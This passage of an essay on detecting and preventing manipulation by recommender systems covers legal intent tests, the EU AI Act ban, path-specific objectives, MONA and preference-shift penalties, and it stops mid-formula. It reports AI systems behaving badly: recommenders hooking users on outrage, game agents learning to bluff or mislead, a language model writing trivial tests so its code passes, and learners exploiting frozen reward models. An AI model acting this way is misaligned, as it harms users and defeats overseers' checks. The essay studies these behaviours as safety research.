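Many people would still blame a recommender, or whoever runs it, for a user's lost sleep if that was certain to follow. The criminal law has a category for such results. Ashton first sets out four conditions for direct intent, here applied to a system that acts and causes some result:

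- The system could have acted differently.
- It can observe or infer the result.
- By its own estimate, the action can cause the result.
- It aims at the result, or had alternatives that it expected to be less likely to cause it.

A result can be intended without being likely. An assassin who shoots from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. Anything necessary to an intended result is also intended. In an English case from 1960, a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption was still guilty because his plan required corrupting an official. By this rule, a recommender that aims at 21 clicks intends to hook the user, since it cannot get more than 15 from someone who stays balanced.

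Ashton defends the second half of the last condition on the grounds that courts do the same when they infer a purpose from someone's choice to fire a loaded gun at another person's head. Taken literally, though, this half covers every avoidable effect that the system foresaw. The site whose adverts annoy its users could have shown fewer, so it would count as directly intending the annoyance.

Ashton treats foreseen side effects separately, as *oblique intent*. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows they will die if the bomb goes off. He obliquely intends their deaths even if the bomb is unreliable, because the test is whether death is almost certain if his plan succeeds. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the deaths would be unintended, so Ashton adds oblique intent to their framework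 in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021).

A recommender that predicted that hooked users would almost certainly sleep badly would therefore obliquely intend the bad sleep. This seems fairer than treating the lost sleep as an accident, but it gives companies a reason to avoid building systems that predict such harms. A model that predicts only clicks doesn't estimate anyone's sleep, so it neither foresees nor obliquely intends the bad sleep. When people avoid finding out about their own wrongdoing, courts have sometimes treated this "wilful blindness" as knowledge. They could apply this to the company, but it is hard to see how they could apply it to the model, which never chose what to predict.

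### Changing the world and watching the system

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) keeps the basic comparison but applies it to particular circumstances. It adds equations and probabilities to causal influence diagrams, so that a diagram specifies how much each variable affects the others. Its running example is a recommender that is rewarded when the user watches a video. Suppose the best outcome for the recommender is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which the recommender cannot cause. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an agent intends to bring about the best of the possible outcomes it is trying to affect, so their definition implies that the recommender intends the user to "watch" while asleep but not while awake.

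Ward and colleagues fix an outcome only where the recommender's choice affects it. They prove that on their definition an agent cannot intend an outcome it believes it cannot influence, and that a diagram permits an intention exactly when it permits an instrumental control incentive. When a diagram permits both, a system can still have one without the other. The site with the annoying adverts has an instrumental control incentive over its users' annoyance, but it would show the adverts for the income even if the users were going to be annoyed anyway, so it doesn't intend to annoy them.

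In the running example, the recommender knows whether the user is in the mood for comedy or drama. It can show her what she wants or an addictive video that she will watch in either mood, and both policies earn the full reward. Ward and colleagues conclude that the addictive policy intentionally causes her to watch, because the recommender would have no reason to prefer it if she were going to watch regardless. The same reasoning applies to the helpful policy, so intending to get someone to watch can't be what makes the addictive policy manipulative. The criterion has to specify an intended change in the user state, and then it faces the same problem as the incentive criterion, because the lecturer also intends to change what her students know.

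These definitions all rely on the system's beliefs and goals, which an auditor usually cannot observe, so Ward and colleagues give a behavioural version. The auditor guarantees an outcome in the environment and checks whether the system's behaviour changes. If it does, the system intended that outcome, provided that, as before, nothing unnecessary was guaranteed. The two versions agree as long as the system always adapts optimally and keeps its original policy only when that policy earns strictly more than the alternative.

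They illustrate the test with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. Researchers had trained one system on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin in front of it, it kept running to the right, so it had never intended to get the coin. A system trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end of the level once the coin was in front of it, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

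Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When told to make the user say "banana", the model hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if he had mentioned an apple. In a case that was harder to interpret, the model translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that the model had translated the text in order to teach him. A likelier explanation is that the extra sentence made the subject of the text more obvious to the model. The auditor therefore has to guarantee the outcome without changing anything else that the system responds to.

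### Testing a recommender that has already been trained

This is particularly difficult with a recommender, which has no input for "hooked". Suppose engineers run the trained three-day policy in a simulator where every user becomes hooked on day two, whatever they are shown. On day one, the policy's record of the user is the same as before, so it still shows outrage. Because its behaviour hasn't changed, the test finds no intention. If the engineers instead retrain the recommender in the altered simulator, it learns to start with the mixed feed and collect 23 clicks, and the test finds an intention to hook.

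Retraining seems the better version of the test for recommenders. A fixed policy can't respond to a change that leaves no trace in its record, so we can't learn why it shows outrage from its failure to respond. It shows outrage because training favoured the choice that led to more clicks later, and retraining tests this. A critic could say that the intention then belongs more to the training process than to the finished policy. I think that's right, but it hardly matters to an auditor, who wants to know what purpose the outrage serves.

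An alternative is to find the system's model of the world and read its expectations directly. Ashton sees this as a great advantage that algorithms have over human defendants, whose minds a jury cannot inspect. But many recommenders have no explicit model to read. The simple learning algorithm in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated political feed estimated the reward each action would lead to, without predicting that anyone would become polarised. Carroll and colleagues hope that interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside trained models, will eventually help.

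The simulated feed would be a good place to try the retraining test. For part of each run, its recommender showed left-wing users right-wing posts that they rarely clicked on. The experimenters could retrain the system on simulated users who polarise at the halfway point whatever they have seen. If the retrained system stopped showing those posts, the original system had shown them in order to polarise users.

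Doing this on a real platform would take much more work. The company would need a simulator that predicts how real people change, and any mistake in it could change the verdict. With 20 yes-or-no features of the user state, the auditor could also fix about a million combinations, each requiring its own training run. Ward and colleagues concede that checking every combination is infeasible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest limiting the number of outcomes considered together, and checking only single features and pairs would reduce the number of runs to 210.

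### Whose intention counts

If an engineer sets out to hook users and builds a feed that does it, the feed is her tool and her intention is the one that matters. The case is harder when a team intends only to raise engagement but its system learns to hook people. Ashton warns of a responsibility gap in such cases, because courts cannot convict the system and the people who built it may not have intended to hook anyone.

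A court may look for a human intention behind an algorithm, as one did in the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2*. A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led to trades at about 250 times the going rate. A programmer had set that price months earlier for his trading program to use when there was no market data. The exchange argued that the trades were a mistake the other side had known about. Because the program always gave the same output for the same input, the court asked what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote it, and the exchange lost. This approach doesn't transfer easily to a recommender that learned its policy, because nobody wrote the instruction to start with outrage.

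Testing the system's intention could help close the gap by changing what the company knows. Engineers who had seen their recommender stop showing outrage once users were guaranteed to be hooked could no longer plausibly deny knowing what the outrage was for. If they released it anyway, they would at least be knowingly putting their users at risk. Carroll and colleagues insist in any case that attributing intent to a system does not relieve its designers of responsibility for making it safe.

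### Manipulation without intention

Some philosophers think that manipulation doesn't require an intention to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues describe Marcia Baron's view that it is enough to intend some aim and be reckless about how one achieves it. A company that wants more engagement and doesn't ask where it comes from fits this description. Recklessness in criminal law generally means consciously taking an unreasonable risk, and Ashton points out that automation changes how such risks add up. If a new ranking has a one-in-10,000 chance of hooking any given user, a platform with a million users should expect it to hook about 100, so the company can be almost certain that it will hook somebody even though the risk to each user is tiny.

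Engineers would find it harder to train a system not to be reckless than to train it not to intend harm. They would need to rank the possible harms by severity and decide how much risk of each is reasonable, which depends on a standard from outside the system. A system without beliefs also can't consciously disregard a risk, so it is more natural to accuse the company of recklessness than the system.

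Klenk defines manipulation as influence that aims at some result but is indifferent to whether it reveals reasons, and he holds that a system's function can supply the aim. In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), an essay for Cardiff University, he treats manipulation, persuasion and coercion as kinds of non-accidental influence, which need not be intended. What YouTube's recommender optimises for justifies the metaphor that it "wants" people to stay on the site. Klenk can therefore treat people, groups and recommenders in the same way.

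The usual reply is that a concept of manipulation that doesn't require intention covers too much. Carroll and colleagues consider a definition that counts influence as manipulation if it is covert, harmful and rewarded by the training objective. A system might exert such influence once, while trying out actions at random, and never do it again. It seems wrong to call this manipulation, because the system did it by accident.

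Klenk can accept this example, since his view also excludes accidents. The reply is stronger against the breadth of his account, which counts both the mixed feed and the outrage as manipulation. The intention test can identify the outrage on day one as something the system did in order to change the user.

On the other hand, the test clears some systems that deserve criticism. The one-day recommender may show outrage to a hooked user for years without intending to hook her. If the company can see this in its data and does nothing, it seems right to blame the company for recklessness, as Baron's standard does. It therefore seems best to apply that standard to companies and use the intention test only for systems.

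### The EU's prohibition

The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, reports that amendments adopted in July 2026 added two prohibitions to Article 5.

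The word "purposefully" suggests that the Act requires intention, but the phrase about objective or effect suggests that it doesn't. One way to reconcile them is to require that somebody choose a manipulative technique on purpose, but not that they aim to distort anyone's behaviour. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which reads the Act alongside the European Commission's guidelines, goes further and concludes that the ban on manipulative techniques applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. If so, "purposefully" must refer to something like Klenk's functions, or it adds very little. The guidelines do not settle such questions for the courts. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that they are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

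Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, proposed a stricter reading of "purposefully". The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 already contained the word and the alternative of objective or effect. They would identify purposefully manipulative techniques by incentive, intent and covertness, using Ashton's conditions to test for intent. This would give regulators definite criteria, but it would also make the ban much harder to apply to a recommender, because regulators would have to show what the system foresaw.

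The Act's definition of an AI system includes software that generates recommendations, so it covers feeds. Under the broader reading, a regulator could try to ban the three-day recommender based on the effect of the outrage, without using the retraining test. She would have a reasonable argument in the version with misleading clips, because they impair the user's ability to make an informed decision. But she would have almost no argument in the version with the real scandal, where accurate reporting improves that ability, even though the recommender's intention is the same in both.

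Significant harm would be harder to establish. Three days of angry scrolling probably don't amount to it, though months of lost sleep might. The Future of Privacy Forum says the overall threshold is high and some of the conditions are highly subjective.

Franklin and colleagues identified another weakness in the ban, which covers people's behaviour rather than their preferences. They worried that a system could change what someone wants now and cause harmful behaviour only much later, when the connection would be hard to prove. The outrage feed does this on a small scale. On the day it hooks the user, her behaviour shows only three clicks, two fewer than she would have made with the mixed feed.

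## Training a recommender without an incentive to change its user

A user may have been hooked on an outrage feed for months before it causes behaviour that a regulator could object to. Engineers could step in earlier by changing the training objective so that the recommender gets no reward for hooking her. A one-day horizon, which counts only reward from the next day, would do this, but it would also ignore every other later effect, including the visits a site loses by serving clickbait.

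In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues proposed a more selective remedy called a path-specific objective. The recommender still optimizes over a long horizon, but its objective counts only the reward that an action produces through causal paths that avoid a delicate state.

### Scoring an action as if the user had not changed

Delicate states are *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate influence can easily do harm. Designers often cannot prevent this harm by rewarding only the right changes. There may be no ranking of political views that a company could ethically reward, or engineers may not trust themselves to write down the ranking they have in mind. The law may forbid the reward, as it might for a system that profits from moving a market price. If the delicate state is the reward mechanism, a penalty for tampering may be useless, because a system that alters the mechanism may also remove the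 penalty.

Most work on such problems tries to specify a better reward. Farquhar and colleagues leave the delicate state out of the reward's reach instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the state into a delicate part Z, such as the user's political preferences, and a robust part S, which is everything else.
2. Choose a default action ā to compare with.
3. Estimate Z_ā, the course the delicate state would have taken after the default action.
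4. Score each candidate action a by the total reward expected if a had its real effects on the robust state while the delicate state followed Z_ā. Train the recommender to choose the action with the highest score.

In symbols, the score is

E[U_{π, a, Z_ā}]

where U is the total reward and π is the policy the system expects to follow at later steps. Ordinary training would use Z_a, the course the delicate state takes after the action itself. Because Z_ā is the same for every candidate, no action can gain an advantage by changing the delicate state. In the graphical test for incentives, the path from the decision through Z to the reward has gone.

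The reward can still depend on Z, so the recommender can keep using information about a user's tastes. Unlike a penalty on changing people, the objective creates no incentive to keep those tastes as they are.

In the three-day example, the delicate state is whether the user is balanced or hooked. Suppose the default leaves her balanced. The mixed feed then scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. Outrage would really get 21 clicks, but it scores 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 because the score counts only the clicks a balanced user would make. Training therefore leads to the mixed feed.

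A one-day horizon would work equally well in this example, but only because the example includes only the delicate state. A one-day recommender would choose a clickbait feed that gets 6 clicks on the first day and halves the number of visits afterwards, because the mixed feed gets only 5 clicks a day. If the number of visits is treated as robust, clickbait followed by two days of the mixed feed scores 6 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 11, less than the 15 from showing the mixed feed on all three days. The path-specific objective can thus discourage clickbait, as a long horizon should, without rewarding the recommender for getting users hooked.

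### Filling in the delicate state

The method depends on an estimate of how the user would have developed. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to make this estimate. The most principled is to choose a default policy that people trust and simulate how the delicate state would change under it, which requires a good simulator of the whole system. If engineers lack one but know roughly how preferences develop from day to day, they can assume a rule for that development. The crudest way is to hold the delicate state fixed at its current value, which is reasonable if it would not have changed much.

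Any estimate used must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being scored, or the recommender will again have an incentive to change its user. It also must not depend on the policy being trained, because otherwise the usual guarantees that training will converge would not apply.

The table shows how the three-day example changes under different estimates. Under the assumed rule, which is invented, a balanced user has a 10% chance each day of getting hooked by something outside the feed.

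| How the state is filled in | Chance she is hooked on day 2 | Chance on day 3 | Score of mixed feed | Score of outrage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at balanced | 0% | 0% | 15 | 9 |
| Default policy: always mixed | 0% | 0% | 15 | 9 |
| Assumed rule: 10% a day | 10% | 19% | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Default policy: random feed | 50% | 75% | 11.25 | 16.5 |

A random feed hooks half of all balanced users on the first day, so it is not a neutral default. With this default, the objective scores outrage as though many users were already hooked, and outrage scores highest. On any single day, this happens once the assumed chance of a user being hooked exceeds two in nine.

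How much damage this does depends on what the recommender can detect. If it can detect from her clicks each morning that she is still balanced, it will choose the mixed feed every day, because each new estimate starts from her actual state. If it has to choose a three-day plan in advance, the best-scoring plan is one day of the mixed feed followed by two of outrage, which would actually hook her.

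Freezing the state has a different weakness. It protects the balanced user but does not help a user who is already hooked. Her state is frozen at "hooked", so three days of the mixed feed score 6 and three days of outrage score 27. The recommender therefore shows her outrage every day, although it has no incentive to keep her hooked and nothing in this example could unhook her.

The result is worse if people can recover. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who becomes a conspiracy theorist when a system shows him conspiracy theories and returns to his old self when it stops. If the system learns his preferences while he is a conspiracy theorist and scores everything by them from then on, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing him the theories forever. They call this "reward lock-in". They raise the same worry about a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient approves of while he still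 endorses unhealthy patterns of thought that he might later have come to question.

Engineers could freeze the state at an earlier value, such as the user's preferences on the day she joined. The hooked user would then get the mixed feed, even though she clicks on it only twice a day. But a user who had become interested in politics on her own since joining would still get hardly any political posts.

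### Frozen models and swapped users

Several earlier proposals are versions of the same method. One is to reward the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to recommenders. The predictions come from a frozen preference model, a model of the user's preferences that engineers train separately and then stop updating. This amounts to giving the delicate state a fixed value. The recommender can still gain by finding posts the user would have liked anyway.

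The method works only if the model predicts what the original user would click on. Suppose engineers trained it on records from the outrage feed, where most clicks on outrage came from people already hooked on it. The model would predict many clicks for outrage, so the reward would again include the effect of influencing the user. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if it were offered individually. Carey and colleagues had proposed either assuming that posts don't affect one another or learning from only one post per user. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's essay replies that the assumption is false in practice, and that learning from one post per user would work but leave very little data, which might make recommendations much worse.

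Frozen models also have errors that a learner can exploit. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) trained language models to recommend products, using a frozen model of shoppers' tastes to score the recommendations. The trained recommenders concentrated on fewer products. The frozen model's own rankings don't explain this, since they put 3,407 different products from the beauty catalogue first for one user or another. Otherwise matched training with random rewards hardly changed the number of different products ranked first. The narrowing therefore seems to have come from optimising against the frozen scores. The experiment did not measure changes in shoppers, but it suggests that removing the incentive to change users can leave an incentive to exploit the model's errors.

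Context swapping, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, needs no model of the user. Engineers train several recommenders at once and rotate them through separate groups of users, so that each recommender serves a different group at every step. If a recommender gives up clicks at one step to make its users click more at the next, the extra clicks go to the recommender that serves those users next.

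Krueger and colleagues first tested this on a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. An agent trained only on the present round should never cooperate, and ordinary learners hardly ever did. When they added an outer process that copied the most successful agents, cooperation often appeared. Context swapping brought cooperation back to nearly the original level, although with small populations and frequent copying agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender.

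Farquhar and colleagues explain the failure by treating context swapping as a flawed version of the default-policy method. Each recommender serves users whose preferences other recommenders have shaped, which is roughly what a default policy would provide. But the rotation eventually returns it to users it has influenced before, which weakens the incentive without removing it. The groups also become less alike over time, whereas a proper comparison would start from the same user at every decision.

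### Ice cream and news

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in two simulations. In the first, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts away. The long path earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream has mostly melted by the time the agent arrives. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and his position is the delicate state. The agent can clear the path by pushing him into the river, which earns no reward in itself.

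An ordinary agent pushes the person on the path into the river, takes the short way and earns 10 points. The path-specific agent evaluates every plan as if the person were still on the path, which makes the short way worth nothing, so it takes the long way and earns 1. If the designers had subtracted 11 points for pushing people into rivers, the ordinary agent's behaviour would have earned −1 and the path-specific agent's would still have earned 1. They could have written that penalty for a problem this simple, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows what to penalise.

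They then made the agent choose at random 10% of the time. It sometimes pushed the man in by accident, and when it did, it took the short way. Its average reward rose to 1.43, or 0.9 with the penalty included. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, since an agent should respond to the world as it is. The advantage is less clear for a recommender, where the equivalent is a system that gets a user hooked on outrage while trying things out and then keeps showing it to her.

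The second simulation was the news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more loyal (more likely to come back) when they click on an article, and more interested in whatever type of article they see. The outer process again copies the best recommenders. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a site may try to earn loyalty through good service but should not try to change people's tastes.

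They left the recommenders' ordinary learning unchanged and altered only the score used by the outer process, calculating it as if each user's interests had developed without the recommender. They tried all three estimates of those interests: interests frozen at their starting values, interests under a random default policy, and an assumed rule by which each user's preference for their favourite type of article grew slightly at every step.

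Over 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, the default policy slightly more than the others. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as quickly as before, and training took less than 15% longer. With context swapping, interests drifted less at first because the recommenders learned more slowly. Later the swapping made the recommenders more accurate, and interests ended up drifting further.

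But none of the three methods stopped the drift, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some. The simulation's rules guarantee some drift because people become more interested in anything they see. An accurate recommender causes more drift than a random one because it shows the same types of article to the same people more often. The remaining drift was a side effect of predicting well, which the designers wanted the system to do.

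### When side effects are harmful

Removing the incentive therefore makes a recommender safe only if its accidental effects on the delicate state are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call a state with this property *stable*. They compare the difference between stability and manipulability to that between safety and security in computing. Requiring a programmer to type out a full command to delete a project makes accidental deletion unlikely, but it won't stop anyone who wants to delete the project. Path-specific objectives suit delicate states that, like the project, are easy to damage deliberately but unlikely to be damaged by accident.

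A small change to the three-day example makes it unstable. Suppose a balanced user gives the outrage feed 6 clicks a day instead of 3, because she finds it slightly more interesting than the mixed feed. If the objective scores her as balanced on all three days, outrage gets 18 clicks and the mixed feed gets 15. The recommender therefore shows her outrage, which hooks her on the first day, even though the recommender has no incentive to hook her. The path-specific objective protected her in the original example only because balanced users clicked less on outrage than on the mixed feed.

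Farquhar and colleagues describe a realistic version, in which the content a user finds most interesting, given what she already believes, also happens to radicalise her. A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's essay describes a more extreme version, in which every available post would change the user's opinions, so her opinions will change however the system chooses.

Proving that a state is stable is much harder than proving that it is unstable, which takes only one counterexample. Some sequence of actions can damage any manipulable state, and a system might happen to take those actions while pursuing another goal. Farquhar and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume stability for things that engineers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences.

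The second suggestion seems doubtful for feeds. Competing pressures protect someone's politics when they come at random from many directions. A recommender's side effects are less random, because they all come from showing a user what she is most likely to click on. They may push her the same way every day and crowd out the opposing views that used to balance them. Gorman's co-author Armstrong went further in the discussion of their essay, arguing that a system can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating a variable that its objective ignores.

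### Effects that no experiment can isolate

The score for a recommendation depends on a situation that never occurs. Suppose a recommender shows someone a political video. Watching it may increase her trust in the site, which the engineers count as robust, and shift her political views, which they count as delicate. Both changes affect what she clicks on tomorrow. To score the video, the engineers need to know how much she would click if her trust had developed as it does in someone who watched, but her views had developed as they would have under the default.

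A platform can randomly assign videos to millions of users, but each user either watches a video or doesn't. The platform therefore can't observe someone whose trust responds as if they had watched and whose politics respond as if they hadn't. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows when controlled experiments can determine the effect along chosen paths. They can't if some variable, here watching the video, lies on both a path that counts and a path that doesn't. In the general diagram of a recommender with delicate state, the robust state after the first step is such a variable. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that experiments cannot identify the effects they need beyond a single time step. With only one time step, the method adds little to a one-day horizon.

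Engineers can work out the effects in a simulator by giving the same imaginary user one history for her trust and another for her views. The answer then depends on the simulator's assumptions about how trust and views interact. Weaker assumptions may sometimes bound the effect without determining its exact size. Farquhar and colleagues point out that every approximation they propose still removes the incentive, because the estimate never depends on the action, although a poor approximation gives the wrong scores.

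In Armstrong and Gorman's mobile game, wrong scores could bring the manipulation back. Suppose the designers score each match as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed. Watching the flashy mace always changes both his ranking and his skill, so the system's model may attribute his extra spending to skill alone. His skill would then serve as a proxy for the ranking that the objective formally ignores, so the match with the mace would still score higher and the system would keep choosing it.

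More data might include a few players whose ranking stays the same, but those players could be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because it looks good. The system would then decide how to treat everyone based on what the artist did. A feed could have the same problem if the only people who read a month of posts about immigration without changing their views were, say, journalists who read them for work.

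One commenter on the essay suggests adding the player's skill to the variables that the objective ignores. That would close this loophole, and engineers could close others the same way. But the recommender can plan less with each variable they add, and if they added every variable, it might as well choose opponents at random.

### Deciding what is delicate

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that choosing which variables to mark as delicate is also a moral decision. Marking a variable as delicate prevents the recommender from pursuing good changes in it as well as bad ones. In the cats and pandas example, the site did best by making its visitor fond of pandas. If the objective scores her by her original tastes, five panda posts get only 0.66 clicks, fewer than five cat posts would get, so the site shows her cats and she never discovers pandas.

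In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) trained agents to play two small games, comparing ordinary training with a path-specific objective that ignores the agent's effect on the other player's decision. In the first game, an agent that may be strong or weak defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees this choice decides whether to attack. The agent gets 2 points if there is no attack and 1 point for doing what suits it, which for a weak agent is retreating. With ordinary training, a weak agent learned to bluff by defending, because that earned 2 points and retreating earned only 1. The path-specific objective counted only the point for doing what suited the agent, so the weak agent retreated.

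In the second game, the agent knows a number and the other player bets on it. The agent usually gains when the bet is right, but in a tenth of games it would gain more by misleading the other player. Its reward depends entirely on influencing the bet, so when the objective ignored that influence, every message scored the same and the agent learned nothing. The system that picks maths exercises would have the same problem if its designers marked students' knowledge as delicate.

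A second method did better in that game. Sahbane and colleagues had a program check each new policy for deception and accept it only if it passed, and the agent learned to report the number honestly. Unlike the path-specific objective, the check distinguishes deceiving someone from informing them. But the method had to test every possible situation and start from a policy already known to be safe, and neither is practical for a feed. The check also requires a definition of what the user believes.

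The company has to decide what counts as part of the delicate state, and it has reasons to choose a definition that suits it. Farquhar and colleagues left loyalty out of the delicate state because good service earns it. But a hooked user also keeps coming back. If a platform classified her habit as loyalty, the path-specific objective would reward the recommender for hooking her, just as ordinary training does.

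### Planning through approval

The closest recent relative of these proposals puts human judgement back into the objective. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train a system to maximise only the reward for its next step, but part of that reward is an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later. For a step with immediate reward r and approval A, the system maximises

r + A

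and nothing after it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The system can still carry out long plans, provided the overseer can see the point of each step. They prove that it has no instrumental control incentive over later states or rewards, and they describe the recommender with a frozen preference model as a special case in which the real reward has been dropped altogether.

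One of their experiments has a similar structure to the outrage feed, though none involved recommenders. A language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, earning reward for each test the code passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. When trained one step at a time on the same rewards, the model earned less reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. Writing trivial tests is like hooking the user because both make later reward easier to get.

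Setting the horizon to one, so that a recommender is trained only on immediate reward, doesn't guarantee that it will act as if future rewards don't matter. Krueger and colleagues tested a standard learning algorithm, set to ignore future rewards, in a game against its own previous move. In three of five runs, it still cooperated 80–90% of the time. Because it seldom changed its move, most of its data on cooperating came from rounds that followed cooperation, which led it to overestimate the value of cooperating. A recommender trained on one day's reward could overestimate the value of outrage in the same way if it had mostly shown outrage to people it had already hooked.

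Approval could help the hooked user, whom the frozen objective does not help. She gives outrage 9 clicks and the mixed feed 2, so an overseer who valued the mixed feed at more than 7 extra clicks would change what she sees. The overseer would have to make that judgement before seeing whether she recovered, because *MONA* rules out approval based on an action's observed consequences. Such approval can bring back the incentive to plan for those consequences. Even without it, the system has an incentive to make its recommendations look better to the overseer than they are. Somebody also has to decide how bad it is to be hooked in order to set the value of the mixed feed, and path-specific objectives were meant to avoid that kind of question.

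## Comparing users with how their preferences would have changed anyway

Comparing a user with the person she would have become without the recommender makes it easier to judge how bad it is for her to be hooked. The last of the four criteria uses this comparison to test for manipulation. Under it, a recommender manipulates a user if it makes her preferences develop differently than they otherwise would have.

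### Judging what happened to the user

Suppose a recommender that optimises only one day's reward hooked a user while trying things out and has shown her outrage ever since. The tests for incentives and intentions both clear this system, although she is as hooked as someone whose recommender optimised over three days and earned reward for hooking her. Neither user would be hooked if she had never opened the feed, so a test based on what happened to them flags both systems. In 2023 Carroll and colleagues noted that a definition centred on effects on people would not emphasise incentives. They cite an account of harm by Richens and colleagues with the same structure, in which an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it.

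The comparison also helps with some cases that a judge reading posts could not tell apart. Of the two women whose feeds filled with accurate articles about heart disease, the one with a diagnosis would have read about it anyway, and the healthy one probably would not. If the outrage feed reports a real scandal in the user's city, she would probably have heard about it from neighbours and been angry, but she might never have come across the misleading clips. But somebody has to estimate what would have happened, and a model that has only the clicks will make the same estimate for both women.

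The criterion counts accidental influence as well as deliberate influence. Jones's rival misses the interview whether Jones shoves him or the train lurches, and a test based only on what happened to the rival cannot distinguish the two. The criterion is therefore poorly suited to assigning blame, but a company deciding which recommender to release may care more about the effect. The criterion also does not detect manipulation that fails, or that brings someone to a view she would have reached anyway.

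Carroll and colleagues gave the comparison a general form in 2024. They assume an inaction policy, π₀, which always does nothing. Under π₀ a user's preferences θ could follow various courses over time, each with some probability. A policy π influences her preferences if it changes those probabilities:

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀)

Almost every recommender would meet this condition, which covers both good and bad influence. For a usable criterion, engineers also need a way to measure the size of the difference and a definition of "doing nothing".

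### Forecasting how people will change

A platform cannot observe the same person both with and without a recommender. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed that, before releasing a new policy, a platform use its own records to estimate how users' preferences would change in each case. These records contain the list of items each user saw at each step and the item the user picked.

Engineers begin by training a neural network to estimate a user's current preferences from her history. A list of numbers u represents her preferences, another list x represents each item, and the engagement she gets from the item is the product x·u, which is large when the two lists match. Nobody can observe u, so the engineers have no correct answers to train on. Instead they assume a choice model, a formula for how likely someone with preferences u is to pick each item, and adjust the network until its estimates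 predict the picks in the records. In the experiments, the probability of picking an item was proportional to

(share of the list made up of such items) × e^(β x·u)

where β sets how consistently people pick what they like best.

Engineers can then use the trained network to simulate how a user would respond to a candidate policy. The network estimates her current preferences, the policy chooses a list, and the simulation samples her pick from the choice model. The simulation then adds the list and the pick to her history and repeats these steps. Averaging over many runs gives a forecast of how her preferences would develop under that policy.

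The current recommender may already have changed a user's preferences, so a forecast that starts from what she likes today is not enough. If her views have already become extreme, the forecast will miss how they became so. Carroll and colleagues therefore train another network to infer what she liked at the start from her later behaviour. Engineers can then simulate how her preferences would have developed from there under a different recommender, which gives an estimate of what she would like now if she had never used the current one.

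The choice model is the weakest part of this method. Carroll and colleagues argue that some assumption about how users choose is almost unavoidable, because picks alone do not determine preferences. When they deliberately used a somewhat inaccurate choice model, the estimates remained about as good, but larger errors made them worse. They suggest that engineers can detect a bad choice model because it predicts users' picks poorly. This check would not help with Bob, who clicks on articles about student politics because his friends are in the photos. A model that explains his clicks by an interest in politics could still predict all of them.

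### Scoring items by the preferences a user would have had

A forecast of how users' preferences will change does not show whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues list a few courses of change that they somewhat trust, called *safe shifts*, and treat large departures from them as suspect, which avoids having to define bad change. They give two examples. In the cruder one, the user keeps her initial preferences. In the other, called *natural preference shifts*, her preferences change as they would have if a random recommender had chosen her lists. This deliberately cautious approach will penalise some harmless recommenders, because no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete.

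To measure a departure, they take the items that a user picks under the candidate policy and compare how much she likes them with how much she would have liked them after a safe shift. If xₜ is her pick at step t, uₜ her actual preferences and sₜ her preferences under the safe shift, the distance is

D = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·sₜ]

This distance is large for someone who loves conspiracy videos but would have hated them if she had developed safely.

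The training objective is total engagement minus a multiple of each distance. Suppose the engineers subtract *a* times the distance from her initial preferences u₀ and *b* times the distance from her natural preferences nₜ. Each distance contains her actual engagement, so collecting terms leaves a weight of 1 − a − b on actual engagement. If a and b add up to less than 1, dividing by that weight gives the form that Carroll and colleagues use:

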